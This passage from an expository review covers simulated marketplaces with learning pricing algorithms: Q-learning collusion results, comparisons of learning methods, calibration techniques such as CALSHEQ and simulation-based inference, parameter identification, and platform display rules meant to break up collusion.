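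Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. They note that after a small forced cut, both sellers went below the reduced price, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to where they had settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the response to a cut but dispute that it is punishment, partly because a forced price rise triggers the same response.

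The high profits survived many changes to the market.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Unit costs of 1 and 0.5 | 76% |
| Large random changes in demand | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| 100 permitted prices instead of 15 | 70% |

Some of these declines come from the learning method. Adding a third seller made the table 15 times larger, but β stayed the same, so the sellers explored each entry much less. When Calvano and colleagues gave the three sellers more exploration and a lower learning rate, the gain rose from 64 to about 75 percent. A third competitor therefore reduces collusion less than the 64 percent figure suggests.

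### Why competition authorities took notice

Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements between firms. The simulated merchants made no agreement, exchanged no messages and had no instructions to collude, so an investigator would find no evidence of a conspiracy. Authorities have been fairly tolerant of collusion without an agreement, partly because they think people rarely manage it. Calvano and colleagues argue that if software manages it more easily, this approach will miss more cases.

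They also suggest that an authority could investigate a firm by demanding its pricing algorithm and testing it in a simulation of the industry, which it cannot do with a human manager. Simulated marketplaces could then provide evidence about individual firms, as well as a way to test rules that apply to everyone.

The issue has since reached legislators and courts. Xu and colleagues cite the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2024, and a lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The lawsuit concerns many landlords who use one company's software, whereas the merchants in Calvano and colleagues' experiment learn separately. The experiment also doesn't show that real firms collude in this way. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in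 commercial pricing.

### Choosing the algorithm

A modeller testing a rule has to decide how the merchants will learn, and this choice can matter as much as the rule. Deng and colleagues compared pairs of identical learners in three markets, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Average profit gain | Logit demand | Cheapest seller gets all customers | Cheapest seller favoured, limited capacity |
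|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| DQN | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| PPO | 0% | 0% | 34% |

Suppose a platform tests a display rule meant to break up collusion. With PPO merchants and logit demand, there would be no collusion to break up, and the rule would seem useless. With Q-table merchants in the same market, the rule could seem very effective.

Sellers using the same algorithm, DQN, can also collude to very different degrees. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, describes an experiment by Hettich in which DQN sellers learned to collude faster than sellers with tables and made only slightly lower profits. Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, used DQN in Calvano and colleagues' market and found an average price of 1.646. If both sellers charged that price, their profit gain would be about 57 percent,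 far above the 10 percent that Deng and colleagues found. The three versions of DQN differ in important ways. Hettich's sellers maximise average profit instead of discounted profit, while Banerjee's see a summary of the last eight rounds and choose among six moves relative to the rival's price, such as matching it or making a large cut.

Tables have few settings, each with a clear meaning, and a run takes seconds. The modeller can also inspect every entry and calculate exactly whether a merchant could have done better. Neural networks can handle more sellers and richer information, and they need fewer rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) gave table learners 2,000,000 rounds and neural-network learners 200,000. But networks have many settings with no economic meaning, such as the number of layers, and their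 strategies are harder to interpret. Language models can also act as merchants, without learning prices from scratch.

It is sensible to test the rule with at least two kinds of learner. Xu and colleagues use Q-learning for their main results and repeat them with a simpler bandit algorithm, which does not plan ahead. If a rule works with both, its effect is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them.

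### Memory, prices and speed

Calvano and colleagues' merchants remember one round. A merchant with no memory cannot react to a rival's price cut, while one with a longer memory can tell a brief cut from a lasting one. Longer memories are hard to test with tables. Deng and colleagues found that prices fell as merchants' memory of both sellers' prices increased from one round to three. With three rounds, each table has 171 million entries, but the runs lasted only 1 million rounds, so more than 99 percent of the entries kept their starting values. The lower prices may result from too little training. Banerjee avoids this problem by compressing eight rounds of prices into 375 situations, which record the two price levels, the direction of the rival's recent price changes and how long they have lasted.

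A merchant's learning depends on what it sees and how far back it remembers. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, merchants that saw only their own past prices stayed close to the equilibrium price with one or two rounds of memory. In a rule test, merchants also need to see whatever the rule depends on. If a platform hides any seller that has raised its price in the past month, a merchant that remembers only yesterday's prices will struggle to learn why it has been losing sales.

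The price grid must include the prices that the rule might lead to. Calvano and colleagues' grid starts just below the equilibrium price, which is fine for studying collusion but not for testing the display rule. In the earlier example with μ = 0.5, hiding one seller left customers worse off unless the other cut its price to 1.20. A grid built by this method would not include such a low price, so the rule could not pass the test. Johnson and colleagues' grid reaches down to about the sellers' unit cost, which allows deep price cuts.

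A finer price grid is more realistic but takes longer to learn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the training at 2,000,000 rounds and increased the number of prices from 15 to 100. Their price index fell from 0.64 to 0.24, and the lower value corresponds to a profit gain of roughly 37 percent. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 70 percent with 100 prices. Their runs continued until the strategies settled, which may explain part of the difference.

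Learning speed involves a similar compromise. A merchant with a high learning rate adapts quickly when a rule changes but soon forgets what it learned before, while one with a low rate retains old lessons, including those that no longer apply. When Deng and colleagues paired a learning rate of 0.5 with one of 0.01, the faster learner charged less and earned more. A modeller who varies the rates can therefore create differences in earnings that the rule did not cause. Exploration also affects the results. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites a study in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude at all.

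### Starting untrained or trained

Starting with untrained merchants keeps the comparison clean, since nothing learned under the old rule affects the result under the new one. Their starting Q-values still matter, though. Calvano and colleagues found the lowest gains, still above 70 percent, when they set those values as if rivals would price competitively or punish harshly. When the researchers set all the values very high and switched off random exploration, the merchants learned to collude almost perfectly. High starting values lead a merchant to try every price, because each one at first earns less than its Q-value predicted.

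Real firms are more likely to train their software before using it, then face rivals whose software was trained elsewhere. Calvano and colleagues simulated this by pairing trained merchants with new rivals. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent at first, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

Luo and colleagues let firms choose which trained strategy to start with and how fast to keep learning. They took 1,000 strategies from 500 training runs and paired ones that had not trained together for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if firms set prices every 15 minutes. With equal costs, some combinations of choices gave neither firm a reason to switch, and these produced profit gains of about 50 to 70 percent. With unit costs of 1 and 0.8, collusion did not last because the lower-cost firm did better by competing. Calvano and colleagues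 had found a gain of 76 percent with a much larger cost difference, but their merchants had identical learning settings. Experiments with identical learners may therefore overstate collusion between firms that choose their own software.

Trained merchants are also the better choice for studying the transition after a rule takes effect, but the modeller has to decide how much they explore. If they have almost stopped exploring by then, they may keep their old prices because they never try the alternatives, and a rule that would work on merchants that explore more will appear to have no effect.

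## Fitting the simulation to observed market shares and transactions

After choosing a demand model and a learning method, the modeller still has to set many parameters, such as how many customers each merchant can reach and how much stock it is willing to hold. Records of real markets rarely include these values, but are more likely to include market shares and transaction sizes, which depend on them. Calibration estimates the parameters from these data.

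When merchants follow fixed formulas, the modeller can try out a setting by running the simulation a few times. Learning merchants make this much slower, because a new setting changes what they learn, and the modeller can't tell whether it fits until they have learned again. Take the earlier logit market with prices of 1.50 and 1.60, and suppose that 17 percent of real customers buy nothing. If prices stayed the same, the modeller could match this figure by setting μ, the variety of customers' tastes, to 0.5. But merchants that learned to compete would then raise their prices to about 1.80, the equilibrium for that value, and 25 percent of customers would buy nothing.

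The direct solution is to train the merchants separately for every candidate setting. *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (Hashimoto, Takata et al., 2026) did this for a simulated stock market with 200 traders and three unknown parameters. It tried six values of each parameter, for a total of 216 settings. With 20 unknown parameters, six values of each would make almost 4 quadrillion settings.

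### A market of coffee merchants

Vadori, Ganesh, Reddy and Veloso, researchers at J.P. Morgan, developed a faster method that calibrates the market while the merchants are still learning (*Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*).

The simulated coffee market has 5 or 10 merchants and 500 customers in 10 clusters of 50. Customers in cluster 1 trade 1 unit at a time, those in cluster 2 trade 2 units, and so on up to 10. At each step, every customer wants either to buy or to sell, with equal probability. Customers therefore trade a total of 2,750 units per step, including 500 from cluster 10 and only 50 from cluster 1. The outside facility's public prices drift at random, and customers trade there if no merchant within reach offers a better price.

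A run lasts 60 steps. At each step, a merchant sets its selling and buying prices as percentages above or below the facility's, and decides what fraction of its stock to trade with the facility. Suppose the facility sells coffee at 10.10 and buys it at 9.90. A merchant that sells for 0.5 percent less and buys for 0.5 percent more sells to customers at about 10.05 and buys from them at about 9.95. It makes 0.10 on each unit it buys from one customer and sells to another. If it has 40 units in stock and trades a quarter of them with the facility, it sells 10 at 9.90. It loses 0.05 on each unit it bought at 9.95, but is no longer exposed to a fall in the price of those 10.

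### Types, supertypes and the shared network

The unknown numbers describe the merchants. A merchant's type consists of eleven numbers, which are the fraction of customers it can reach in each of ten clusters and its tolerance for holding stock. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues fit the merchant's supertype instead of its type. The supertype is a probability distribution from which the simulator draws a new type at the start of each run. It has twelve numbers: the probability of reaching a customer in each cluster, and the mean and standard deviation of the stock tolerance. If the probability for cluster 5 is 30 percent, the merchant reaches 15 of the cluster's 50 customers on average, but might reach 12 in one run and 19 in the next.

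Merchant 1 has its own supertype and all the other merchants share another, so the modeller can go from 5 merchants to 10 without adding parameters. But the model treats merchants 2 to 10 as variations on one kind of business, so it cannot match the separate market shares of, say, a supermarket and a café among them.

The shape of the distribution is an assumption too, and it can affect what the merchants learn. Hashimoto and colleagues drew their traders' risk aversion from a bell curve in one version and from a uniform distribution over the same range in another. Traders' orders changed gradually as risk aversion rose in the first version, but in the second, traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at a certain level. The second version also had more traders with extreme levels of risk aversion, and they influenced the prices everyone else learned from.

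All the coffee merchants use the same neural network to choose their actions. Its inputs are the merchant's type, the facility's prices, and the merchant's own stock and recent trades. Merchants with different inputs can act differently, so one that reaches mainly large customers may learn to charge different prices from one that reaches mainly small ones. The network is trained with PPO on all the merchants' combined experience. With 10 merchants and 90 parallel runs of 60 steps, each update uses 54,000 decisions, compared with 5,400 if each merchant had its own network.

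Sharing a network also means that merchants of similar type behave alike. Vadori, Ardon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations*, a follow-up on foreign-exchange dealers, that separate networks would not guarantee this. But Hashimoto and colleagues warn that sharing may limit exploration and let one kind of trader's experience interfere with another's learning. Real competitors also do not pool their experience, which matters if the rule concerns collusion.

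### Where the learning ends

Calibration should compare the targets with the behaviour of merchants that have finished adapting. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues define the end point as a shared equilibrium. Let V(y, x) be the expected reward of a randomly chosen merchant that uses strategy y while all the others use strategy x. Then x is a shared equilibrium if

V(y, x) ≤ V(x, x) for every strategy y.

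When every merchant uses x, a merchant picked at random cannot expect to gain by using a different strategy. A strategy can treat each type differently, so the alternatives include strategies that change the behaviour of only one type.

Training a shared network amounts to self-play. All merchants start with strategy x, and one randomly chosen merchant finds a better strategy y while the rest keep using x. All merchants then switch to y, and the process repeats. The strategies may cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, players would switch from rock to paper, then to scissors and back to rock. Merchants could similarly undercut each other down to cost, raise their prices and start again.

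Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues prove that self-play can get as close as desired to a shared equilibrium in a finite number of steps if the game has a property they call extended transitivity. This property requires a score for each strategy, within fixed limits. For any positive amount ε, there must be a positive amount δ such that whenever a merchant gains more than ε by switching from x to y, the score of y is more than δ above that of x. If scores run from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.01, there can be at most 100 such switches before no merchant can gain more than ε. Rock-paper-scissors has no such score, because the score would have to rise with every switch and yet return to where it started.

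The proof does not establish that the coffee market has this property. In the follow-up, Vadori, Ardon and colleagues suggest checking whether the average reward rises almost steadily during training, as it did for their dealers. A steady rise suggests that the merchants are not cycling through the same strategies, because returning to an earlier one would bring back the earlier reward. But a fall would not prove that they are cycling, because merchants that undercut each other earn less and less even when they are approaching an equilibrium.

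*Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2024) compares two ways of training the households, firms, central bank and government in a simulated economy. The usual method trains everyone at once, while the other trains one participant at a time against the strategies that the others have developed so far. Participants trained one at a time had less to gain, in total, from switching to the strategies that the usual method produced.

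If the merchants have not finished adapting, calibration may compensate for their mistakes with the wrong parameters. For example, if a merchant sets bad prices, calibration might give it too many customers to match its observed market share.

### The CALSHEQ algorithm

Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues call their algorithm CALSHEQ, short for calibration of shared equilibria. It adds another learner, the calibrator, which observes the current supertypes and chooses how much to change each number in them. The calibrator's reward increases as the market gets closer to the targets.

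1. Start with a guess at the supertypes and with untrained networks for the merchants and the calibrator.

2. Begin 90 parallel runs of the market. In each run, the calibrator draws its own changes to the supertypes, so the runs try out different settings.

3. Draw the merchants' types from the new supertypes and let the merchants trade.

4. Measure the market shares and transaction sizes in each run, and calculate the calibrator's reward.

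5. Update the merchants' network to increase the merchants' rewards, and the calibrator's network to increase the calibrator's reward.

6. Repeat from step 2, with each run continuing from the supertypes it had reached, until both networks settle.

The calibrator has to learn more slowly than the merchants. Otherwise it would evaluate new supertypes using merchants that had not yet adapted to them. When the supertypes change only slightly, most of what the merchants have learned still applies. In the theory, the calibrator's learning rate becomes negligible compared with the merchants'. For the experiments, the paper gives only one learning rate, 0.0001, and a penalty on large changes in strategy, so it is unclear how closely they followed the theory.

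In experiment 4, the targets were a market share of 25 percent for merchant 1 and at least 80 percent for all merchants together. With m₁ for merchant 1's share and m_total for the combined share, the calibrator's reward was

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + |0.25 − m₁| + max(0.8 − m_total, 0)).

If merchant 1 has 20 percent of the market and all merchants together have 70 percent, the misses are 0.05 and 0.10, and the reward is 1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.87. The table shows other cases.

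| Merchant 1's share | All merchants' share | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 95% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 70% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 85% | 0.87 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.49 |

A market in which no merchant sells anything still gets a reward of 0.49, so a reward of 0.87 does not mean that the fit is 87 percent right. Very different misses can also give the same reward. For example, the reward is the same whether merchant 1 has a share of 20 percent or 10 percent, which is less than half its target, because the combined share is high enough. Anyone using such a calibration should check each target separately.

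### What the experiments found

Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues ran five experiments.

| Experiment | Merchants | Parameters | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 or 23 | 11: nine percentiles of merchant 1's transaction sizes, at least 15% of the market for merchant 1 and at least 80% for all merchants |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 20: the same, plus nine percentiles for the other merchants |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | The same 20 |
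| 4 | 10 | 23 | 2: 25% of the market for merchant 1 and at least 80% for all merchants |
| 5 | 5 | 23 | 2: 40% of the market for merchant 1 and exactly 80% for all merchants |

For experiment 1, the paper gives 23 parameters in the text but 20 in a table. The targets make merchant 1 a specialist in large orders, with a 10th percentile order size of 8 units and a 90th of 10. The three clusters that trade such quantities account for 1,350 of the 2,750 units per step. If merchant 1 served only them, it would need about 31 percent of their business to reach 15 percent of the whole market.

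For comparison, Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues also calibrated the market with Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and the resulting rewards, then uses the model to choose the next setting. It proposed new supertypes after every 100 training updates, while the merchants kept learning with the same network. When it made proposals every 10 updates, the merchants could not adapt quickly enough and in some cases stopped trading.

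CALSHEQ came closer to the targets on average than Bayesian optimisation, took less time and changed the supertypes more smoothly. In experiment 4, Bayesian optimisation left merchant 1 with a negative reward at the end of training, even though a merchant can always get zero by doing nothing. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to large jumps between settings, which gave the merchants too little time to adapt. Even if the market shares had matched the targets, they would have come from a simulation in which merchant 1 had not learned to avoid losing money.

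Each experiment took about a day on a cloud computer with 96 processors. The published curves average over parallel runs of the market, not over repeated training from scratch, so they do not show how much the results depend on chance.

Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues chose the targets themselves instead of taking them from a real market, and they did not test any rules. Their experiments therefore show that CALSHEQ can steer learning merchants towards chosen shares and transaction sizes, but not how real merchants would respond to a fee. Real targets can also be hard to obtain. In foreign exchange, for example, customers trade with dealers privately, so a dealer cannot easily work out even its own market share.

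### Different settings that fit equally well

A parameter is identified if the data can distinguish its true value from other values. Experiment 1 had about twice as many parameters as targets, and two of those targets were only minimums. Experiment 4 had 23 parameters and two targets. With so few targets, many combinations of parameter values will usually fit equally well.

Different settings can produce the same market share. Vadori, Ardon and colleagues mention that a modeller can raise a dealer's share by making its competitors more averse to risk. In the coffee market, merchant 1 could have a quarter of the trade because it reaches many customers, or because its rivals dislike holding stock and offer worse prices. If a new rule let every customer trade with every merchant, merchant 1 would lose its advantage in the first case but may gain customers in the second.

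CALSHEQ does not reveal this problem. It ends with a range of supertypes instead of a single setting because the calibrator's changes are partly random. The range only reflects how much the calibrator is still varying the supertypes around the solution it found, and equally good solutions may lie far outside it.

Economists have studied the same problem in models that they estimate from data. *Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement* (2019) explains that data cannot distinguish between the parameter values in such a set, although their predictions may contradict each other. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) proves that if equivalent settings give different predictions, the data cannot always determine which prediction is right. However, the modeller does not need to identify every parameter if all the settings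 that fit the data predict the same effect of the rule.

An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. Each month, 1,000 customers buy one unit each. An outside shop sells the product for 10. Of the customers, 480 can buy only from merchant A or the shop, 320 only from merchant B or the shop, and 200 only from the shop. Customers choose a merchant over the shop if the prices are equal, so both merchants learn to charge 10, whatever their costs. The platform then starts charging merchants a fee of 1 per unit sold.

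| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost of A | 9.50 | 8.00 |
| Unit cost of B | 8.00 | 9.50 |
| Shares of A, B and the shop before the fee | 48%, 32%, 20% | 48%, 32%, 20% |
| A's profit per unit at a price of 10, after the fee | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| B's profit per unit at a price of 10, after the fee | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Shares of A, B and the shop after the fee | 0%, 32%, 68% | 48%, 0%, 52% |

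Before the fee, the two populations have the same prices, market shares and transaction sizes, so the modeller cannot tell them apart by calibrating to these figures, even with more months of the same data. But the fee drives out the larger merchant in population 1 and the smaller one in population 2. To distinguish the populations, the modeller would need information about costs, or about what happened when an earlier fee changed.

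### Newer calibration methods

Recent methods aim to reduce the computation needed for calibration, to measure the remaining uncertainty, or both. Bayesian optimisation and related methods use a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts how well a setting will fit. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (Habtemariam and Lee, 2026) tested 48 combinations of search method, surrogate and measure of fit on a model of asset prices and a model of economic growth. The baseline combinations used no surrogate. In the others, the surrogate ranked the candidate settings in each round, and the simulator ran only the top half.

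In the asset-price model, the best combination with a surrogate recovered the known parameters with 20 percent less error than the best baseline and took 32 percent less time. In the growth model, the best combination had 64 percent less error and took 61 percent less time. But these figures are for the best of many combinations. On average, no surrogate made calibration significantly more accurate in the growth model, and the two simplest surrogates made it less accurate in the asset-price model with one of the search methods. The time savings were more consistent. The best combination differed between the models, so a modeller simulating a market of merchants would have to find out which one works there.

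Simulation-based inference estimates a range of plausible settings. The modeller specifies a prior, which is how likely each setting seems before looking at the data. The simulator then runs many settings drawn from the prior, and a neural network learns to infer which settings could have produced the simulated results. When the modeller enters the real results, the network gives the posterior, which is the probability of each setting given those results.

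Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, reduced the number of simulations this takes by training another network to generate additional examples. They tested the method on two versions of an asset-price model, using 1,000 simulations instead of 10,000. Average calibration time fell from about 65 minutes to 10 in one version and from about 68 to 16 in the other. Average accuracy improved in both, although in one version the median was no better than the standard method's.

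In that version, two of the four parameters remained very uncertain even when Zhang and colleagues used the model's exact probabilities instead of a neural network. The price data contained too little information about them. Both parameters described how strongly traders follow price trends, so a test of a rule against trend-following would have to allow for a wide range of values.

These savings may not be enough for learning merchants. The traders in the asset-price model choose among ready-made forecasting rules, so they need no training. Learning merchants might have to be trained again for each simulation. If each training run took a day, 1,000 simulations would take almost three years on one machine.

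One solution is to train merchants for many settings at once. In *ADAGE*, Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) treat calibration as a leader-follower game, in which the leader chooses the parameters and the followers learn strategies that depend on them. In one experiment, they trained a dealer whose aims ranged from maximising profit to maximising market share. Its single strategy worked much like five strategies trained separately, each for a different aim. But this dealer was the only learner in its market. The coffee merchants' network also uses each merchant's own type, but not its rivals' supertypes, so it still has to adapt when those change.

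The leader in ADAGE calibrates the model when its reward is closeness to real data, but it can also design rules, such as a tax, when its reward is people's welfare. A modeller has to keep these tasks separate by holding the fitted parameters fixed while the rule changes. Otherwise the leader could improve the outcome by altering the merchants instead of the rule.

Two of these studies used data from outside the simulator. Evans and colleagues fitted a model of producers who forecast prices to the results of a laboratory experiment with people. Calibration reduced the average error from 0.013 to 0.005, compared with 0.010 for the textbook equilibrium. They measured the error against samples from the same experiment, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts new data. Hashimoto and colleagues used records from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Their calibrated market met all four of their criteria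 for realistic behaviour, but some were loose. For example, the correlation between trading volume and the size of price changes was 0.16 in the simulation and 0.43 in the real data, which counted as a match because both were positive.

| Method | What it produces | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training for every setting | The fit of each setting tried | One training run per setting | Practical only with few parameters |
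| CALSHEQ | One group of similar settings that fit | One long training run | Does not look for other solutions |
| Search with a surrogate | Usually one best setting | Fewer simulations than a plain search | The best surrogate depends on the model |
| Simulation-based inference | A probability for each setting | A thousand or more simulations in the tests above | Depends on the prior and on a realistic simulator |

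*Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) warns that a network trained for simulation-based inference may not transfer well to new data. One way to check the network is to simulate markets with known parameters and see whether its 90 percent ranges contain the true values about 90 percent of the time. Passing this test does not show that the simulator is realistic, and Zhang and colleagues note that real market data would require a separate check for that.

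### Carrying the uncertainty into the rule test

It is better to keep every setting that fits the data within the margin of error than to keep only the best-fitting one, which ignores the uncertainty in the fit. If a merchant's real share varies by two percentage points from month to month, a setting that misses the average by half a point is not clearly worse than one that matches it exactly. For each setting kept, the modeller then trains the merchants with and without the rule and records the difference.

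The simplest way to report the result is to give the smallest and largest effects. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) takes this approach, basing its predictions on the whole set of parameters consistent with the data. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) calculates the smallest and largest effects as a distribution moves away from the one the modeller assumed. In a logit market, that could mean letting customers' tastes depart somewhat from the extreme value distribution.

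The average effect can be misleading. In the invented example, merchant A's share after the fee is zero in one population and 48 percent in the other, so the average of 24 percent is wrong for both.

In simulation-based inference, if two settings produce exactly the same data, their relative probabilities after calibration are the same as in the prior. A modeller who considered both populations equally likely at the start would still give each a probability of 50 percent after fitting the shares, however many months of data there were. A stated 50 percent chance that a fee drives out the larger merchant would then reflect the prior, not the data. Repeating the calculation with a different prior would make this visible.

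A platform or regulator can still make a decision when the range of effects is wide, but the decision then depends on how much risk it will accept. *Structural models for policy-making* (2021) illustrates this with two government measures, one of which is better at high values of an uncertain parameter and the other at low values. Or suppose a fee cap has an 80 percent chance of raising consumer surplus by 5 per customer and a 20 percent chance of lowering it by 10. The expected gain is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. A regulator that cares about the average would adopt the cap, while one that wants to avoid the worst outcome would not.

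*Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement* proposes prioritizing the parameter values whose predictions change least when the modeller alters other assumptions. This narrows the range, but stable predictions can be wrong. In the invented market, both populations give stable predictions if the shop's price changes slightly, but one of them is incorrect.

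Testing many settings takes a lot of computing time. With 20 settings, five seeds each, and training with and without the rule, the modeller needs 200 training runs. At a day each, they would occupy one machine for more than six months. If that is too long, the modeller can choose a few settings that fit equally well but differ as much as possible in whatever the rule affects, such as merchants' profit margins in a test of a fee. If the results are similar even across these settings, more runs are unlikely to change the answer. If the results differ, it may be better to spend money on data that can distinguish between the settings than on more runs. In the invented market, a few supplier invoices would be enough.

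## Testing rules for which sellers are displayed

A platform that chooses which sellers to display can send more customers to sellers that cut their prices and fewer to those that raise them. It can do this without knowing sellers' costs or banning any price. Amazon's buy box is the best-known rule of this kind, and *Competition for Prominence* lists similar schemes at Walmart, Otto in Germany, Fnac in France and Bol.com in the Netherlands. In that paper's model, some customers compare every offer and the rest consider only the recommended one. The marketplace does best by recommending the seller with the lowest price after adjusting for quality, because this increases sales and therefore fees.

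### Showing only the cheapest sellers

Johnson and colleagues call the simpler of their two rules price-directed prominence. In each round, customers see only the k lowest-priced of the n sellers. If several sellers tie for the last spot, the platform picks among them at random.

Suppose first that the sellers compete, each setting its price as if there were no later rounds. A seller about to be hidden can get back on display by slightly undercutting a rival, and will gain from doing so as long as any profit is left. Prices therefore fall to unit cost. Customers gain from the lower prices but have fewer products to choose from. With logit demand, showing k products instead of n is as bad for customers as raising every price by μ × ln(n/k). When all the competing sellers are displayed, they charge more than μ above cost, so the fall in price outweighs the lost choice whenever ln(n/k) is at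 most 1. This holds if the platform shows at least 37 percent of the sellers, hence the earlier limit of 63 percent hidden.

In the market with two sellers and μ = 0.25, hiding one of them hurts customers as much as a price rise of 0.17. But competition for the single place lowers the price from 1.47 to 1.00, so consumer surplus rises from 0.72 to 1.00.

With full collusion, the same rule harms customers. Two colluding sellers charge 1.925 if both are displayed but 1.80 if only one is, because a price cut on one product then no longer takes sales from the other. This price drop of about 0.12 is less than the 0.17 customers lose by having less choice, so their surplus falls from 0.33 to 0.29. Johnson and colleagues prove that surplus falls in this way for any number of fully colluding sellers.

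Hiding sellers also makes a price cut more tempting, since whoever undercuts the others gets all the customers for that round. When only one of n sellers is displayed, full collusion can last only if sellers value the next round's profit at least 1 − 1/n times as much as this round's. For two sellers, that threshold is 50 percent. The simulated sellers value the next round's profit at 95 percent of this round's, so in theory the rule would not stop them from colluding.

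### Rewarding low prices in later rounds

The second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, gives the seller on display an advantage that lasts:

1. In the first round, the platform displays only the cheapest seller and gives it the advantage for the next round.

2. In each later round, the seller with the advantage remains the only one on display, and keeps the advantage, provided that it has not raised its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed amount, called ADV.

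3. If it breaks either condition, the cheapest seller in that round takes over both the display and the advantage.

With an ADV of 0.30, a seller charging 1.60 keeps its place against a rival at 1.35 but loses it to a rival at 1.25.

The advantage protects a seller that undercuts a collusive price. Suppose two sellers collude at 1.80 and are displayed equally often, so each earns an average of 0.276 per round. One of them cuts its price slightly, wins the place and then lowers its price to 1.30. To win the place back, the rival would have to charge less than 1.00, which is below its cost. The first seller can therefore earn 0.283 in every later round, more than its share of the collusive profit. Both sellers want this position but only one can hold it, so they compete until the price reaches cost. Collusion fails even if the sellers are patient, because the rival cannot punish the price cut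 without selling at a loss. In this example, surplus would rise from 0.33 with full collusion and both products displayed to 1.00 with one product displayed and priced at cost.

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Supplement to “Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms”*, analyse two changes that would make the dynamic rule less harsh. In the first, the platform cancels the advantage at random times, so that a hidden seller regularly gets a new chance. Prices still fall to cost if the advantage is large enough and the cancellations are rare enough. In the second, customers see k sellers instead of one. The proof that prices fall to cost then requires

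k(k − 1) × exp(a/μ) < n − k,

where a is product quality. With a = 2 and μ = 0.25, showing two sellers would require a market of almost 6,000. Collusion is easier to sustain with more sellers on display, because they earn more from it and more of them are visible to punish a price cut. In a small market with varied tastes, the theory therefore gives no assurance that a platform can have both the lowest prices and a choice of products.

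### What Q-learning sellers did

In the 2020 experiments, Johnson and colleagues varied the share of customers who saw only one seller; the rest saw both. The dynamic rule used an ADV of 0.30. The table gives changes relative to the market without a rule. Its results for price-directed prominence are from the case where all customers saw one seller, and those for the dynamic version use the share that worked best.

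| | Varied tastes, μ = 0.25 | Close substitutes, μ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One-round equilibrium price | 1.473 | 1.100 |
| Learned price without a rule | 1.682 | 1.737 |
| Price-directed prominence: price | −7% | −8% |
| Price-directed prominence: surplus | −7% | +35% |
| Dynamic version: best share seeing one seller | 96% | 99% |
| Dynamic version: price | −18% | −15% |
| Dynamic version: surplus | +25% | +75% |

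The sellers responded to price-directed prominence in much the same way in both markets, but customers lost in one and gained in the other. With μ = 0.25, the price had to fall by 0.17, or 10 percent, to make up for the lost choice. With μ = 0.05, it had to fall by only 0.035, or 2 percent. Whether the rule passed the test therefore depended more on the modeller's choice of μ, which represents customers' tastes, than on what the sellers learned.

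The dynamic version did better in both markets. In the published article, Johnson and colleagues explain that it stops the algorithms from taking turns being displayed and splitting the profits. But prices stayed far above the theoretical price of 1.00. With μ = 0.25, an 18 percent fall brings the price to about 1.38.

Some of the gap arises because sellers have difficulty learning. When every customer saw only one seller, much of the dynamic rule's benefit disappeared, because a hidden seller earns zero at any price that fails to win the place and so can't tell from its profits whether to raise or lower its price. If even 4 percent of customers see both products, each price change affects the seller's profit and it can learn. A larger advantage caused a similar problem. In theory, once ADV is large enough for prices to fall to cost, increasing it further makes no difference. In the simulations,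 surplus rose with ADV at first and then declined, because a larger advantage widens the range of prices over which a seller's profit doesn't change.

The sellers saw the previous round's prices but not who held the advantage, so the same prices could bring very different profits for no visible reason. Johnson and colleagues ran another version in which sellers knew who had been on display in the previous round, which doubled the number of situations in each table to 450. With μ = 0.25, the best gain in surplus rose from 25 to 50 percent, and the benefit no longer collapsed when all customers saw one seller. A platform that adopts such a rule therefore has a reason to explain it to the people who write the sellers' software.

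Across the 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, with 70 percent of customers seeing one seller, the dynamic version raised surplus in 68 percent of cases in the market with μ = 0.25, compared with 13 percent for price-directed prominence. In the market with μ = 0.05, the two rules raised surplus about equally often, in 80 and 83 percent of cases, although the dynamic version's gains were larger. With a third seller in the market where μ = 0.25, the dynamic version raised surplus in 98 percent of combinations and price-directed prominence in none.

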